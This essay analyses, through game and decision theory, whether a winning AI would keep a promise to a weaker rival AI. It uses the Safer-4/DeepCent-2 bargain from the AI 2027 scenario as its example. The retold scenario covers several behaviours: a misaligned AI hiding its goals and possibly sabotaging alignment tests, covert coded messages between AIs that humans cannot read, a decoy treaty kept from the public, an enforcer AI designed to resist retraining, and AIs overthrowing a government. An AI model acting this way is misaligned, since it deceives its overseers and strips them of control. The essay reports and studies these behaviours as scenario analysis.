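# Why a winning AI might keep a promise to a weaker rival AI

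## The bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2

Two parties that can seriously harm each other usually have something to gain from a bargain. A bargain is harder to reach when one of them expects to grow much stronger, because once it has, it can keep whatever it still owes and the other can no longer punish it. The weaker party may see this coming and prefer to fight while it still can. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain good for both sides fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Most writing on the subject concerns states, firms and rulers. The problem matters for advanced AI too, since one AI system might pull far ahead of another within months, and it is unclear what court could hold either to a contract.

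*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives a detailed example. The story splits into two endings late in 2027, after a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against its makers. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with Agent-4 and its successors, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down and starts again from an older design whose reasoning people can read. The bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 takes place in the slowdown ending.

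*AI 2027* describes that ending as more hopeful but does not recommend it, and Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it is a "terrifying path". The dates are also uncertain. When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but a footnote puts their median guesses between 2028 and 2035.

By April 2028 in the story, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field). Safer-4 is aligned, meaning it has the goals and principles its developers intended. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, soon has a superintelligence too, but DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Training has left it with goals of its own, which it hides.

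### How the two AIs come to terms

American and Chinese diplomats try to reach a deal before the AIs do. In December 2027 they discuss a treaty to slow AI development. They have several ways to check compliance, including inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, and tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips. Their engineers think such a scheme could work, but the governments aren't convinced and don't want to look as if they are giving in, so they do nothing. OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's computing power, and China is considering war to stop the gap from growing.

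At a summit in June 2028, the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system. The Chinese suspect a ruse and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by Safer-4 on their own machines. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, which nobody can easily check because DeepCent-2 has been running security in the Chinese datacenters for some time.

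In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its Chinese overseers' knowledge. It admits that it is completely misaligned, but in terms it could deny if the message leaked. A footnote in *AI 2027* suggests that it does this through hints and coded phrases in text it writes for the public, which Safer-4 can read but humans cannot. DeepCent-2 does not care about China. It wants to accumulate power, computing hardware and certain kinds of information forever, and to spread into space for the resources. It asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for its cooperation. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked, and that it hopes one day to help its American masters fill the universe with thriving colonies.

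These aims conflict less than one might expect, because DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and Safer-4 has a great deal. They divide space according to power. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of it and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They set the exact shares by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to haggling. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install a client state, if Safer-4 wants to, in return for an extra few percent of the resources.

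The AIs still need a way to enforce the deal. They draft a second treaty for the public, a decoy that gives both governments nearly everything they have been asking for. Enforcing the decoy will secretly enforce the real deal too. The two AIs will design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries will replace their old chips with these under ordinary international monitoring. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

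The swap takes months, during which either side could still cheat. In *AI 2027*, both countries upgrade at the same pace, so they finish at about the same time and neither gains an edge by pulling out. They can also replace the most important chips first, so that a side that cheats would lose a lot even early on. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. Some old chips will escape the swap, but this does not worry the AIs. Once most of the chips on both sides of the Pacific run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

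Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government learns that it has lost control of its AI systems when they sabotage its attempt to suppress the protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup then leads to elections. The two superintelligences have been planning this for years. Similar changes follow in other countries. A world government forms, called the United Nations but evidently controlled by the United States, and rockets leave for the rest of the solar system.

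DeepCent-2 has to keep its side of the bargain long before Safer-4 does, and by the time Safer-4's turn comes it may be far stronger. By 2030 DeepCent-2 has given up its weapons, its independence and China. The story ends with people settling the solar system and preparing to go further, before anyone has had to hand over a distant star. The short summary on the *AI 2027* website describes the Chinese AI as getting "some resources in the depth of space in return for its cooperation now".

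### An enforcer in place of trust

The bargain does not depend on either AI being honest. *AI 2027* says of trust between the two that "there is none, and they both know it." Consensus-1 can be called a treaty AI, meaning an AI that the parties to a bargain design together to enforce it. As long as Consensus-1 works, Safer-4's attitude to promises makes no difference to DeepCent-2.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the closest thing to a later comment from the group behind the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose its events and think them at least plausible. In this scenario, Agent-4 escapes and allies with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. The two build enough weapons to threaten the world, then offer a settlement to Elara-3, an aligned American AI. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and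 Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. As in the first scenario, the AIs build a Consensus-1 to enforce the terms.

In the commentary on this scenario, the author writes that the optimal policy for Agent-4 and Deep-2 would be to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power." Their alliance holds because each continues to need the other, so neither can ever seize power alone. The settlement with Elara-3 lacks this mutual dependence. Elara-3 might improve until it could easily dispose of the other two, or they might acquire a decisive weapon, so all three need something stronger than themselves to enforce the terms. The author compares this to citizens who accept a government so that their neighbors cannot rob them. An attempt to write an ending without Consensus-1 ran into problems, and the author is unsure whether that reflects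 a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

The follow-up assumes, without argument, that any party able to defect safely, including the winner, will defect. Kokotajlo's remarks on the scenario don't address this assumption. He finds the shift from upheaval to grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, and concedes that Agent-4 gave up too easily in the original slowdown ending.

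His more recent work deals with treaties between governments. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview with him about *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. One of its principles is that if the agreement collapses, the datacenters built since it began should be destroyed, so that both countries return to roughly where they started. This is meant to prevent either country from growing strong under the treaty and then leaving it. As with Consensus-1, the parties do not have to rely on each other's word. The authors do not seem to have argued anywhere that a superintelligence would honor such a deal if nothing enforced it.

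But Consensus-1 could fail to enforce the bargain. Its power comes from running on most of the world's chips, and a robot economy that keeps doubling will build many more, some of them far from Earth. If enough of the new chips ran something else, Consensus-1 would lose that power. A much cleverer AI might also find a way to override it.

The bargain might also have been flawed from the start. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the three AIs are fairly sure, but "not entirely confident", that they have built the secret agreement into Consensus-1's goals. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen raises a worse possibility about a similar deal in the race ending, which is that the weaker AI may be unable to tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it while they design their common successor.

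Suppose that one of these things has happened. DeepCent-2 has done everything it agreed to do, and Safer-4 could now take the whole of space without losing anything. Safer-4 is then what this report will call the Winner, the party that has become strong enough to break the bargain without being punished by the other. To renege is to break a bargain after receiving what the other side agreed to give. Does the Winner still have any reason not to renege?

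### The bargain in numbers

The scenario gives no percentages for the main split, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the resources at stake total 100 units. A war would destroy 20 of them and leave the victor with the other 80, and Safer-4 would have an 80% chance of winning. The deal avoids the war and splits the full 100 units 80 to 20.

| Outcome | Safer-4 | DeepCent-2 |
|---|---|---|
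| War (expected value) | 64 | 16 |
| Both keep the deal | 80 | 20 |
| Safer-4 reneges after victory | 100 | 0 |

War is worth 64 units to Safer-4 and 16 to DeepCent-2, which are 80% and 20% of the 80 units that survive. Both sides prefer the deal to fighting, but they would also prefer any other split that gives Safer-4 more than 64 units and less than 84.

DeepCent-2 can expect 16 units from war. Disarming gets it 20 units if Safer-4 keeps its promise and nothing if Safer-4 breaks it, so DeepCent-2 should disarm only if it thinks Safer-4 is at least 80% likely to keep the promise. Safer-4 ends up with 80 units if DeepCent-2 trusts it, but has to fight and expects 64 if not, so being trusted is worth 16 units to Safer-4 beforehand. After victory, Safer-4 gets 80 units by keeping its promise or 100 by breaking it, so betrayal is worth 20.

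Safer-4 never faces a choice between the 16 and the 20, so comparing them doesn't show that betrayal wins. While the two AIs are still bargaining, Safer-4 would willingly give up its later freedom to renege if DeepCent-2 wouldn't trust it otherwise. Once it has won, it already has the benefit of having been trusted, and only the 20 units are left to decide about. Safer-4 would do best if it were trusted and then broke the deal. Whether it can do that depends on how well DeepCent-2 can predict what it will do.

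Safer-4 can partly make up for doubts about its word by offering more. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which considers bargains between humans and misaligned AIs, concludes that an AI unsure of receiving what it was promised will need more generous terms to make up for the risk. If Safer-4 offers 30 units, DeepCent-2 needs to be only about 53% sure of receiving them, and Safer-4 would keep 70, which is still better for it than war. But Safer-4 would then gain 30 units by reneging, instead of 20. If Safer-4 means to keep its promise, it will not offer more than 36 units, because beyond that it would do better to fight, and even at 36 DeepCent-2 has to be about 44% sure. An AI that means to cheat can promise any amount, so a generous offer is poor evidence of good faith.

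The example also assumes that every unit is worth the same, which may not be true for real parties. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 accepts a quarter of space although its side would probably win a war, because it hates the destruction war would bring and prefers a small but certain share to the risk of losing everything. Avoiding war is worth more to such an AI than it is in the example. It is less clear what the AI would do once it was safe. It might care little about getting more, or it might see that it could now take the other three quarters of the universe.

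Game theorists often illustrate failures of cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The months of chip replacement are somewhat like this, since either side could cheat while the other complied. The final stage is more lopsided because DeepCent-2 decides first whether to disarm. Safer-4 then decides whether to keep its promise, knowing what DeepCent-2 did and having nothing more to fear from it.

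What a rational Winner does at that point depends partly on what rational choice is. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed competing decision theories, and four of them matter for this case:

- Causal decision theory: choose the act whose effects from now on are best.
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act that would be the best news, given everything already known.
- Updateless decision theory: act on the policy that would have looked best before learning which situation one is in.
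- Functional decision theory: choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted.

An agent that follows causal decision theory and wants only resources takes the 20 units unless doing so will lose it resources later. The other three theories can take into account that DeepCent-2 once had to guess what Safer-4 would do, but in different ways and under different conditions.

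### Force, gain and value

The question of whether the Winner would keep its word combines three separate questions, and an argument that answers one may not answer the other two.

One question is whether anything can force the Winner to keep its promise. The treaty AI, Consensus-1, could do so if it works, and so could weapons that the loser has kept in reserve. *AI 2027* relies entirely on this kind of enforcement. But a party that DeepCent-2 can still punish is not yet a Winner in the strict sense, and a treaty AI that cannot be overridden would prevent even a true Winner from reneging.

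Another question is whether the Winner, assuming it is free to refuse, would get more of what it already wants by keeping its promise. It might, if someone whose cooperation it still needs is watching how it treats DeepCent-2. In the example, the benefit would have to be worth more than 20 units. For an agent that follows causal decision theory, the benefit would also have to lie in the future. Such an agent would not treat the usefulness of having been trusted in 2028 as a reason to keep the promise in 2040.

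The last question is whether the Winner values keeping its word. Many people keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off and nobody would ever find out if they didn't. An AI might have the same trait, and would then be willing to give up the 20 units. Whether it has that trait depends on its goals, not just its intelligence. DeepCent-2 is described as wanting power, hardware and information, and nothing in that list suggests that it would give up the units if the positions were reversed.

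Safer-4 is a harder case, because its values are supposed to come from other people. OpenBrain trains its models on a written specification of goals and principles, including honesty, but a rule against lying to users may not cover a promise to a hostile AI. Safer-4 also answers to the Oversight Committee, the group of executives and officials, including the President, that controls OpenBrain's AIs. Since Safer-4 told the White House everything, the committee can know what DeepCent-2 was promised and could order Safer-4 to break the promise. DeepCent-2 would then have to trust both Safer-4 and a committee it has never bargained with.

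## Game theory: reputation and the last round

A Winner that cares only about resources will keep its promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. DeepCent-2 can no longer inflict that loss, so someone else would have to. Among people, the loss often comes from a damaged reputation. A merchant may stay honest only because cheating one customer could drive away the others. Whether a Winner has the same reason to keep its promise depends on what dealings it still has ahead of it, and with whom.

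### How repeated dealing makes honesty pay

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each might follow the "grim strategy" of cooperating until somebody defects, then defecting forever. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, uses this strategy to show how cooperation can last. A player who faces it can profit by defecting once, but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round.

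Whether that is worth it depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. Let C be the payoff per round while both players cooperate, T the payoff in the one round when a player defects against a cooperator, and P the payoff per round once cooperation has collapsed. Cooperating forever is worth C/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

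δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P).

In Rasmusen's example, C is 5, T is 10 and P is 0, so the threshold is 0.5. Even a player who cares half as much about the next round as about this one has reason to cooperate.

The same analysis applies to the bargain between the two AIs if we assume, unrealistically, that the 100 units arrive afresh every year and that DeepCent-2 can take up arms again whenever Safer-4 cheats it. Safer-4 would get 80 units a year by keeping the bargain. If it cheated, it would get 100 that year and 64, its expected return from war, each year after. It should keep the bargain if its discount factor, δ, is at least 20/36, or about 0.56. The discount factor must also account for the risk that there is no next round. Even a very patient Safer-4, with a δ of 0.99, would cheat if it saw only a 50% chance of another round, because its effective discount factor would be about 0.5.

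Patience makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. The folk theorem of game theory implies that a long enough future can support almost any pattern of behavior, including constant defection.

A true Winner is in a different position, because DeepCent-2 cannot fight again. After cheating, Safer-4 gets 100 units every year instead of 64. P is now larger than C, so no amount of patience makes honesty the better choice. A very long-lived AI may well care about the distant future, but that helps DeepCent-2 only if someone will then be able to make Safer-4 worse off for having cheated.

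### How a known ending undoes cooperation

If both players know that the game will last exactly twenty rounds, neither can punish the other after the twentieth, so both defect in that round. In the nineteenth, both know that they will defect in the twentieth whatever happens now, so they have no future cooperation to protect and defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

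In the economist Reinhard Selten's "chain-store paradox" (1978), a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open a shop. The store can fight a newcomer with a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market. In the last town the store will share, because a price war would hurt it and, as Kreps and Wilson put it in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), "there are no later entrants to demonstrate for". Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the store will share there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Every competitor enters and the store never fights. Yet fighting the first newcomer seems a sensible way to frighten off the rest, and Selten, though he accepted the logic, did not expect sensible people to follow it.

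The store's problem concerns threats, but promises unravel the same way. Suppose DeepCent-2 gave up its weapons in twenty stages, and Safer-4 handed over one unit of resources after each stage. Once the last weapons are gone, Safer-4 has no reason to hand over the last unit. DeepCent-2 foresees this and keeps its last weapons, if they are worth anything to it. Safer-4 then gains nothing by handing over a unit after the nineteenth stage, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier exchange. Dividing a bargain into small stages is therefore not enough to save it if both sides are perfectly rational, know this about each other, and know which stage is the last.

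### A small doubt about the other player

In experiments, people who know how long a game will last often cooperate for much of it anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to explain this without assuming that the players are foolish. Their only change to the standard game was that one player, Column, believes there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

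A rational Row can exploit this belief. If it defects while Column is cooperating, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and from then on both defect. If it keeps cooperating, Column remains unsure and they both continue to cooperate. Early in a long game, Column's doubt is worth much more to Row than a single successful defection.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on how likely one player thinks the other is to be playing tit for tat, but not on the length of the game. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator loses 1. If Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is playing tit for tat, the paper's formula implies that Row will imitate tit for tat whenever more than 72 rounds remain, whether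 the game lasts a hundred rounds or a million. Kreps and colleagues add that the limit is loose, so defection may start even later. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor.

Kreps and Wilson solve the chain-store problem in a similar way. Suppose a newcomer gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if the store fights, and newcomers think there is a 10% chance that this store enjoys price wars. Newcomers then stay out until only three towns are left. If they think the chance is one in a thousand, they stay out until nine are left. A store that would rather not fight is still willing to fight in the early towns, because giving way even once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy price wars.

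The result depends on the truth about a player not being common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Suppose Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. As long as Row is unsure whether Column knows, Row will keep up the act, and Column will pretend to believe it because that gives Column a higher payoff.

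Cooperation also depends on what Column suspects about Row. Suppose Column suspects only that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, while everyone is certain that Column is selfish. Kreps and colleagues find that both then defect throughout, because even a Row who enjoys mutual cooperation won't cooperate with someone who is sure to defect in the last round. DeepCent-2 is in Column's position, since it has already admitted that it is selfish. So it may matter whether DeepCent-2 suspects Safer-4 of following a fixed rule about promises or only of enjoying mutual cooperation.

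These results give Safer-4 a good reason to behave well during the months of chip replacement, but no reason to keep its promise after it wins. A rational Row still defects in the last round, and an ordinary store still gives way in the last town. The theory also implies that DeepCent-2 can learn very little from Safer-4's good behavior. A sincere promise-keeper and a patient cheat act alike in the early rounds, so Column has no reason to change its estimate of Row. In the running example, DeepCent-2 has to be 80% sure of receiving its 20 units, all of which come at the end. If it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Safer-4 is sincere, it will still think so after a year of flawless conduct.

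*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) returns to the chain store, but lets everyone receive outside news about the store's true character after each town. A longer game makes a fierce reputation more valuable, but it also gives others more time to learn what the store is really like. If the news is informative enough, and price wars cost the store enough, a store with a weak reputation cannot keep newcomers out even at the start of a very long game. By analogy, if others have good ways of studying Safer-4 besides watching how it treats its partners, an insincere Safer-4 has less to gain from keeping promises for show. A sincere Safer-4 would benefit, because others could learn that it is sincere and trust it.

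### Who is left to punish the Winner

For reputation to protect DeepCent-2, somebody has to find out about the betrayal, take it as a sign of how Safer-4 would treat them, have something that Safer-4 still wants, and be willing to withhold it. They might not be willing. Rasmusen points out that a tit-for-tat player who suffers a first defection may do better to let it pass, because retaliation starts a cycle that hurts both sides. If q is the chance that all four conditions hold, and L is what Safer-4 would then lose, reputation protects the 20 units only if q × L is more than 20.

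The closest onlookers are the humans Safer-4 serves. The White House already knows about the bargain, and the public, which has seen only the decoy treaty, may find out. Notes to *AI 2027* suggest that cheap AI will help ordinary people investigate who runs their country. The notes also list property rights in space among the things a society will have to decide together, so someone may ask why a fifth of space is unavailable.

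While these humans control Safer-4, they can withhold a great deal from it, including chips and permission to keep operating. But they also gain if it reneges, because the 20 units would go to the United States and its allies. They might reasonably think that cheating a hostile AI reveals little about how Safer-4 treats its friends, just as few people distrust a spy for lying to the enemy. They would have more reason to worry if Safer-4 broke the promise without asking them, though the disobedience would probably bother them more than the broken promise.

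Their power to punish may also weaken. By 2029 in the story, Safer-4 has become Safer-∞, an ever-improving system whose skill at public relations calms much of the dissent. A Winner that shapes what people hear has less to fear from their opinion. If Safer-4 is aligned, it will still care what they think, but because of its values rather than to protect its reputation.

Other AIs on Earth would be harder to fool, and they have more reason to see the betrayal as a threat to themselves. Suppose the treaty AI failed in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, and Elara-3 became strong enough to seize Deep-2's half of space but was not yet safe from Agent-4. Agent-4 would expect its own share to be next, and could fight or stop cooperating. This would give Elara-3 a good reason to keep its word to Deep-2, but only until it could defeat both rivals. At that point neither could help the other. Elara-3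 could not reassure them by handing over their shares one at a time, because when the last rival's turn came, there would be no other rival whose trust Elara-3 still needed. Weaker AIs might still have labor or knowledge to offer, but a superintelligence can build its own workers and is unlikely to value their help at 20 units.

Safer-4's own copies are better placed to know what it did. As they spread through space, they may be years apart by radio and will have to rely on agreements they cannot check quickly. An AI known to break its word might find its distant copies harder to deal with. But copies that share Safer-4's goals would see DeepCent-2's 20 units as a gain for all of them, and they can trust each other because they want the same things. Safer-4's reputation among its copies becomes a serious concern only if their goals drift apart. Even then, a copy might treat a promise to another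 copy differently from a promise to a defeated rival.

Another difficulty is that the AI that has to keep a promise may be a successor to the one that made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a young AI may make a sincere promise and still be unable to bind the far more capable AI it becomes. They draw a cautious analogy to adults, most of whom don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

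Each generation of AIs might have a reason to keep the previous generation's promises, so that the next generation will keep its own. Backward induction doesn't rule this out, because there is no obvious last generation. But an AI that can give its successor the goals it wants doesn't need the successor to feel bound by promises. If it can't do this, it has little assurance that its successor will care about the example it sets by keeping old promises.

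### What a small chance of punishment is worth

Alien civilizations are the last candidates, and the only ones that could be as powerful as the Winner. Nobody knows whether Safer-4 would ever meet one, so the question is how much weight to give a small chance of meeting one.

Suppose Safer-4 sees a 1% chance of meeting a civilization that would learn of the betrayal and punish it. Reneging gains 20 units, so for the risk to outweigh the gain, Safer-4 would have to lose more than 2,000 units in such a meeting, because 1% of 2,000 is 20. Losing all 100 units that Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 were dividing would make the expected loss just one unit. The aliens would have to withhold something far more valuable, such as access to a much larger region of space or technology that Safer-4 could never develop alone.

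A 1% chance is also a lot to assume, because the aliens must exist within reach, learn what happened, believe it, care about a broken promise between two AIs on another world, and be a civilization that would have treated an honest Safer-4 better. The last condition rules out civilizations that attack every stranger and those that trade with anybody. If the meeting is millions of years away, Safer-4 may also discount it. At half weight, the necessary loss doubles to 4,000 units.

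The calculation changes greatly if the promised share is tiny. The table shows how large a loss would deter Safer-4 if the chance of punishment were 1%, and what chance of punishment would deter it if the punisher took all 100 units.

| Promised share (units) | Loss needed at a 1% chance | Chance needed if Safer-4 would lose everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |
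| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |

A Winner that owes one-millionth of its resources might keep its promise because of a possibility it considers very remote. But this reasoning is fragile, because at odds of one in a million, Safer-4 would also have to consider equally remote reasons to break it, such as a future war in which it needed all its resources, or a loser that uses its small share to become dangerous again.

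In the running example, DeepCent-2 would not accept such a small share, since it can expect 16 units from war. A much weaker party might accept it. If its chance of winning were only 0.1%, war would be worth 0.08 units to it, so a reliable promise of 0.1 units would be better. Fear of distant punishment therefore helps parties that started with little bargaining power more than it helps a strong rival that gave up a real chance of victory.

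### Whether victory is the last round

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to give up even a small share of the universe. Their main example is a bargain between humanity and a young AI that humans can still shut down. The AI promises humans part of the universe in exchange for being allowed to grow. They argue that once it has grown, nobody can punish it and it has no use for humans' goodwill, so it will keep everything.

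Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that real games rarely have a known last round, because people usually can't be sure they will never meet again, and reputations last. They answer that sometimes "it is pretty obvious that the game is over", as when one side becomes so dominant that retaliation is no longer realistic. Their example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans.

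They also explain why people keep promises in such situations more often than this argument predicts. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, and natural selection could not easily produce people who are honest only when honesty will benefit them. A general distaste for cheating was easier to produce. A capable AI could get the same benefits by working out, case by case, when honesty is useful. If they are right, such an AI would keep its word to partners it still needs, and DeepCent-2 could not infer from this how the AI will behave after winning.

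The argument also applies to Safer-4, with one reservation. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that two superintelligences might make a binding deal if each could read the other's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. That would change what DeepCent-2 agrees to before the victory, but it would not create a new audience afterwards.

A stronger objection is that the Winner may not know that it has won, and even slight uncertainty about when a game ends can change how players act. *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Neyman, 1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the players almost certainly know the number exactly. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) finds that players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end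 can still cooperate, even when their deadlines are so closely related that they are almost common knowledge.

But in these games each player can still hurt the other in the next round, if there is one. The players are unsure how many rounds remain, not whether their partner has become helpless. The results therefore apply best to an AI that has nearly won. DeepCent-2 might have hidden weapons or secret copies of itself, and Consensus-1 might recover after an apparent failure. (Safer-4 might also wonder whether someone is staging its victory as a test.)

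Even then, the amount DeepCent-2 could destroy matters as much as the chance that it would retaliate. Suppose its hidden weapons could destroy 20 units, as much as the war in the running example. If Safer-4 reneged and DeepCent-2 was certain to retaliate, Safer-4 would end up with 80 units, exactly what it gets by keeping its promise. If retaliation was less than certain, Safer-4 would do better to renege. If the weapons could destroy 50 units, Safer-4 would do better to keep its promise only if the chance of retaliation exceeded 40%.

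Safer-4 can also wait, because it does not have to hand over distant stars for a long time. Meanwhile, it can search for hidden weapons and improve its defenses. Rasmusen's treatment of endings helps show when waiting would work. A game with the same chance of stopping after every round looks the same however long it has lasted, so the players never get closer to a last round. If the game must stop by some date, the time left shrinks as that date approaches, even if nobody knows exactly when it will end. Hidden weapons on Earth are more like the second case, because a thorough search will eventually find them or make their existence very unlikely. Unknown civilizations are more like the first, because there may always be more space that Safer-4 has not explored.

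Lasting records could make those civilizations matter more. A betrayal that everyone forgets can harm Safer-4 only in the near future, but a permanent record could reach parties that do not exist yet. Safer-4 would control most of the archives after its victory and might erase them. DeepCent-2 could guard against this by broadcasting the terms of the bargain into space before it disarms, because no ship could catch the signal. Anyone who later found Safer-4 in possession of everything could compare that with the terms, but they would have to decide whether to believe an AI with an obvious reason to lie about a bargain that both parties had kept secret from the public. Even a perfect record would not make Safer-4 more likely to meet someone able to punish it. If the chance of such a meeting were 1%, Safer-4 would have to expect a punishment of at least 2,000 units to justify giving up 20.

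## Decision theory: promises made to someone who can predict you

A Winner that worries about its reputation is thinking of partners it may still need, but the past may also matter. DeepCent-2 gave up its weapons because it expected 20 units in return, and if it had expected nothing, Safer-4 would have had to fight. An agent that considers only what its acts will cause ignores this because it can't change the past. Some decision theorists, many of whom work on AI, think it can still be a reason to hand over the 20 units, as long as DeepCent-2 was able to foresee what Safer-4 would do.

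### The hitchhiker and the driver

The usual argument uses a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops beside him. The driver will take him to town if he will pay once they arrive. The man has no money with him, and nobody in town can make him pay. In the version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016), both people are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who made a career of reading faces and can tell very reliably whether someone is honest.

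*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare in this story at $1,000, treats dying as equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and has the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. The driver therefore almost always rescues a man who will pay and leaves one who won't. Once the man is safe in town, paying gains him nothing, so if he is selfish and thinks clearly, he knows in the desert that he won't pay. The driver will almost certainly detect this and leave him to die, when being someone who pays would have lost him only $1,000.

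In the bargain between the AIs, DeepCent-2 is the driver and Safer-4 is the hitchhiker. DeepCent-2's disarmament corresponds to the ride, war to the desert, and the promised fifth of space to the fare. The hitchhiker would die in the desert, and the fare is a thousandth of what the ride is worth to him. Safer-4 would still get 64 units from war. Disarmament would be worth 36 units to it if it gave up nothing in return (100 instead of 64), but keeping the promise takes away 20 of them. Safer-4 therefore gains less than the hitchhiker from being the kind of agent that keeps its promise, and DeepCent-2 has to predict more accurately than the driver if that gain is to survive its mistakes. For now, we can assume it makes none.

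### The choice under each theory

The four decision theories agree that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o),

where a is an act, x is everything the agent has observed, and U(o) is how much it values an outcome o. The term P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of that outcome in an imagined world where the agent does a. The theories disagree about how to imagine that world.

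A causal decision theorist compares acts by their effects and holds everything else fixed. Once Safer-4 has won, its choice can't change the fact that DeepCent-2 disarmed, so if it reasons this way, it breaks its promise and takes the extra 20 units.

An evidential decision theorist asks how likely each outcome is, given the act and everything already known. This can lead to different choices from causal decision theory, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99% of the time sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the player to take that box alone. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because people who do that get $990,000 on average, while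 people who take both get $11,000.

An evidential Safer-4 would also renege. AIs that keep promises tend to get deals, but Safer-4 already knows that it got this one, so learning that it is about to pay would tell it nothing more about DeepCent-2, only that it will be 20 units poorer. If it had to decide before finding out whether DeepCent-2 had signed, keeping the promise would be evidence that it will get 80 units, and reneging would be evidence that it will get 64. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential reasoner in this kind of situation would pay for a blindfold to avoid finding out before it decides. A Winner probably couldn't avoid finding out, because it would see that its rival had disarmed.

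Updateless decision theory goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai (2009). It describes an AI as a program that takes in all its memories and observations and returns a decision. The world is a larger program, which may run the AI's program in several places. The AI should return the decision that has the best consequences across all of them together, without first discarding the possibilities that its observations seem to exclude. In the running example, the world runs Safer-4's program twice on the input "I have won and DeepCent-2 is helpless". The first run happens inside DeepCent-2 in 2028, as it works out what Safer-4 would do, and the second is the real decision. If the program returns "keep", DeepCent-2 signs and Safer-4 ends up with 80 units, but if it returns "renege", DeepCent-2 fights and Safer-4 can expect 64.

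Dai later changed the theory so that the AI chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal summary. A policy f assigns an output to every possible input. Before looking at its actual input, the AI computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is how probable that history is if the AI follows f. It finds the policy with the highest total, and only then looks up the output which that policy assigns to what it has observed. For Safer-4, the policy of keeping its promise after a victory scores 80 and the policy of reneging scores 64.

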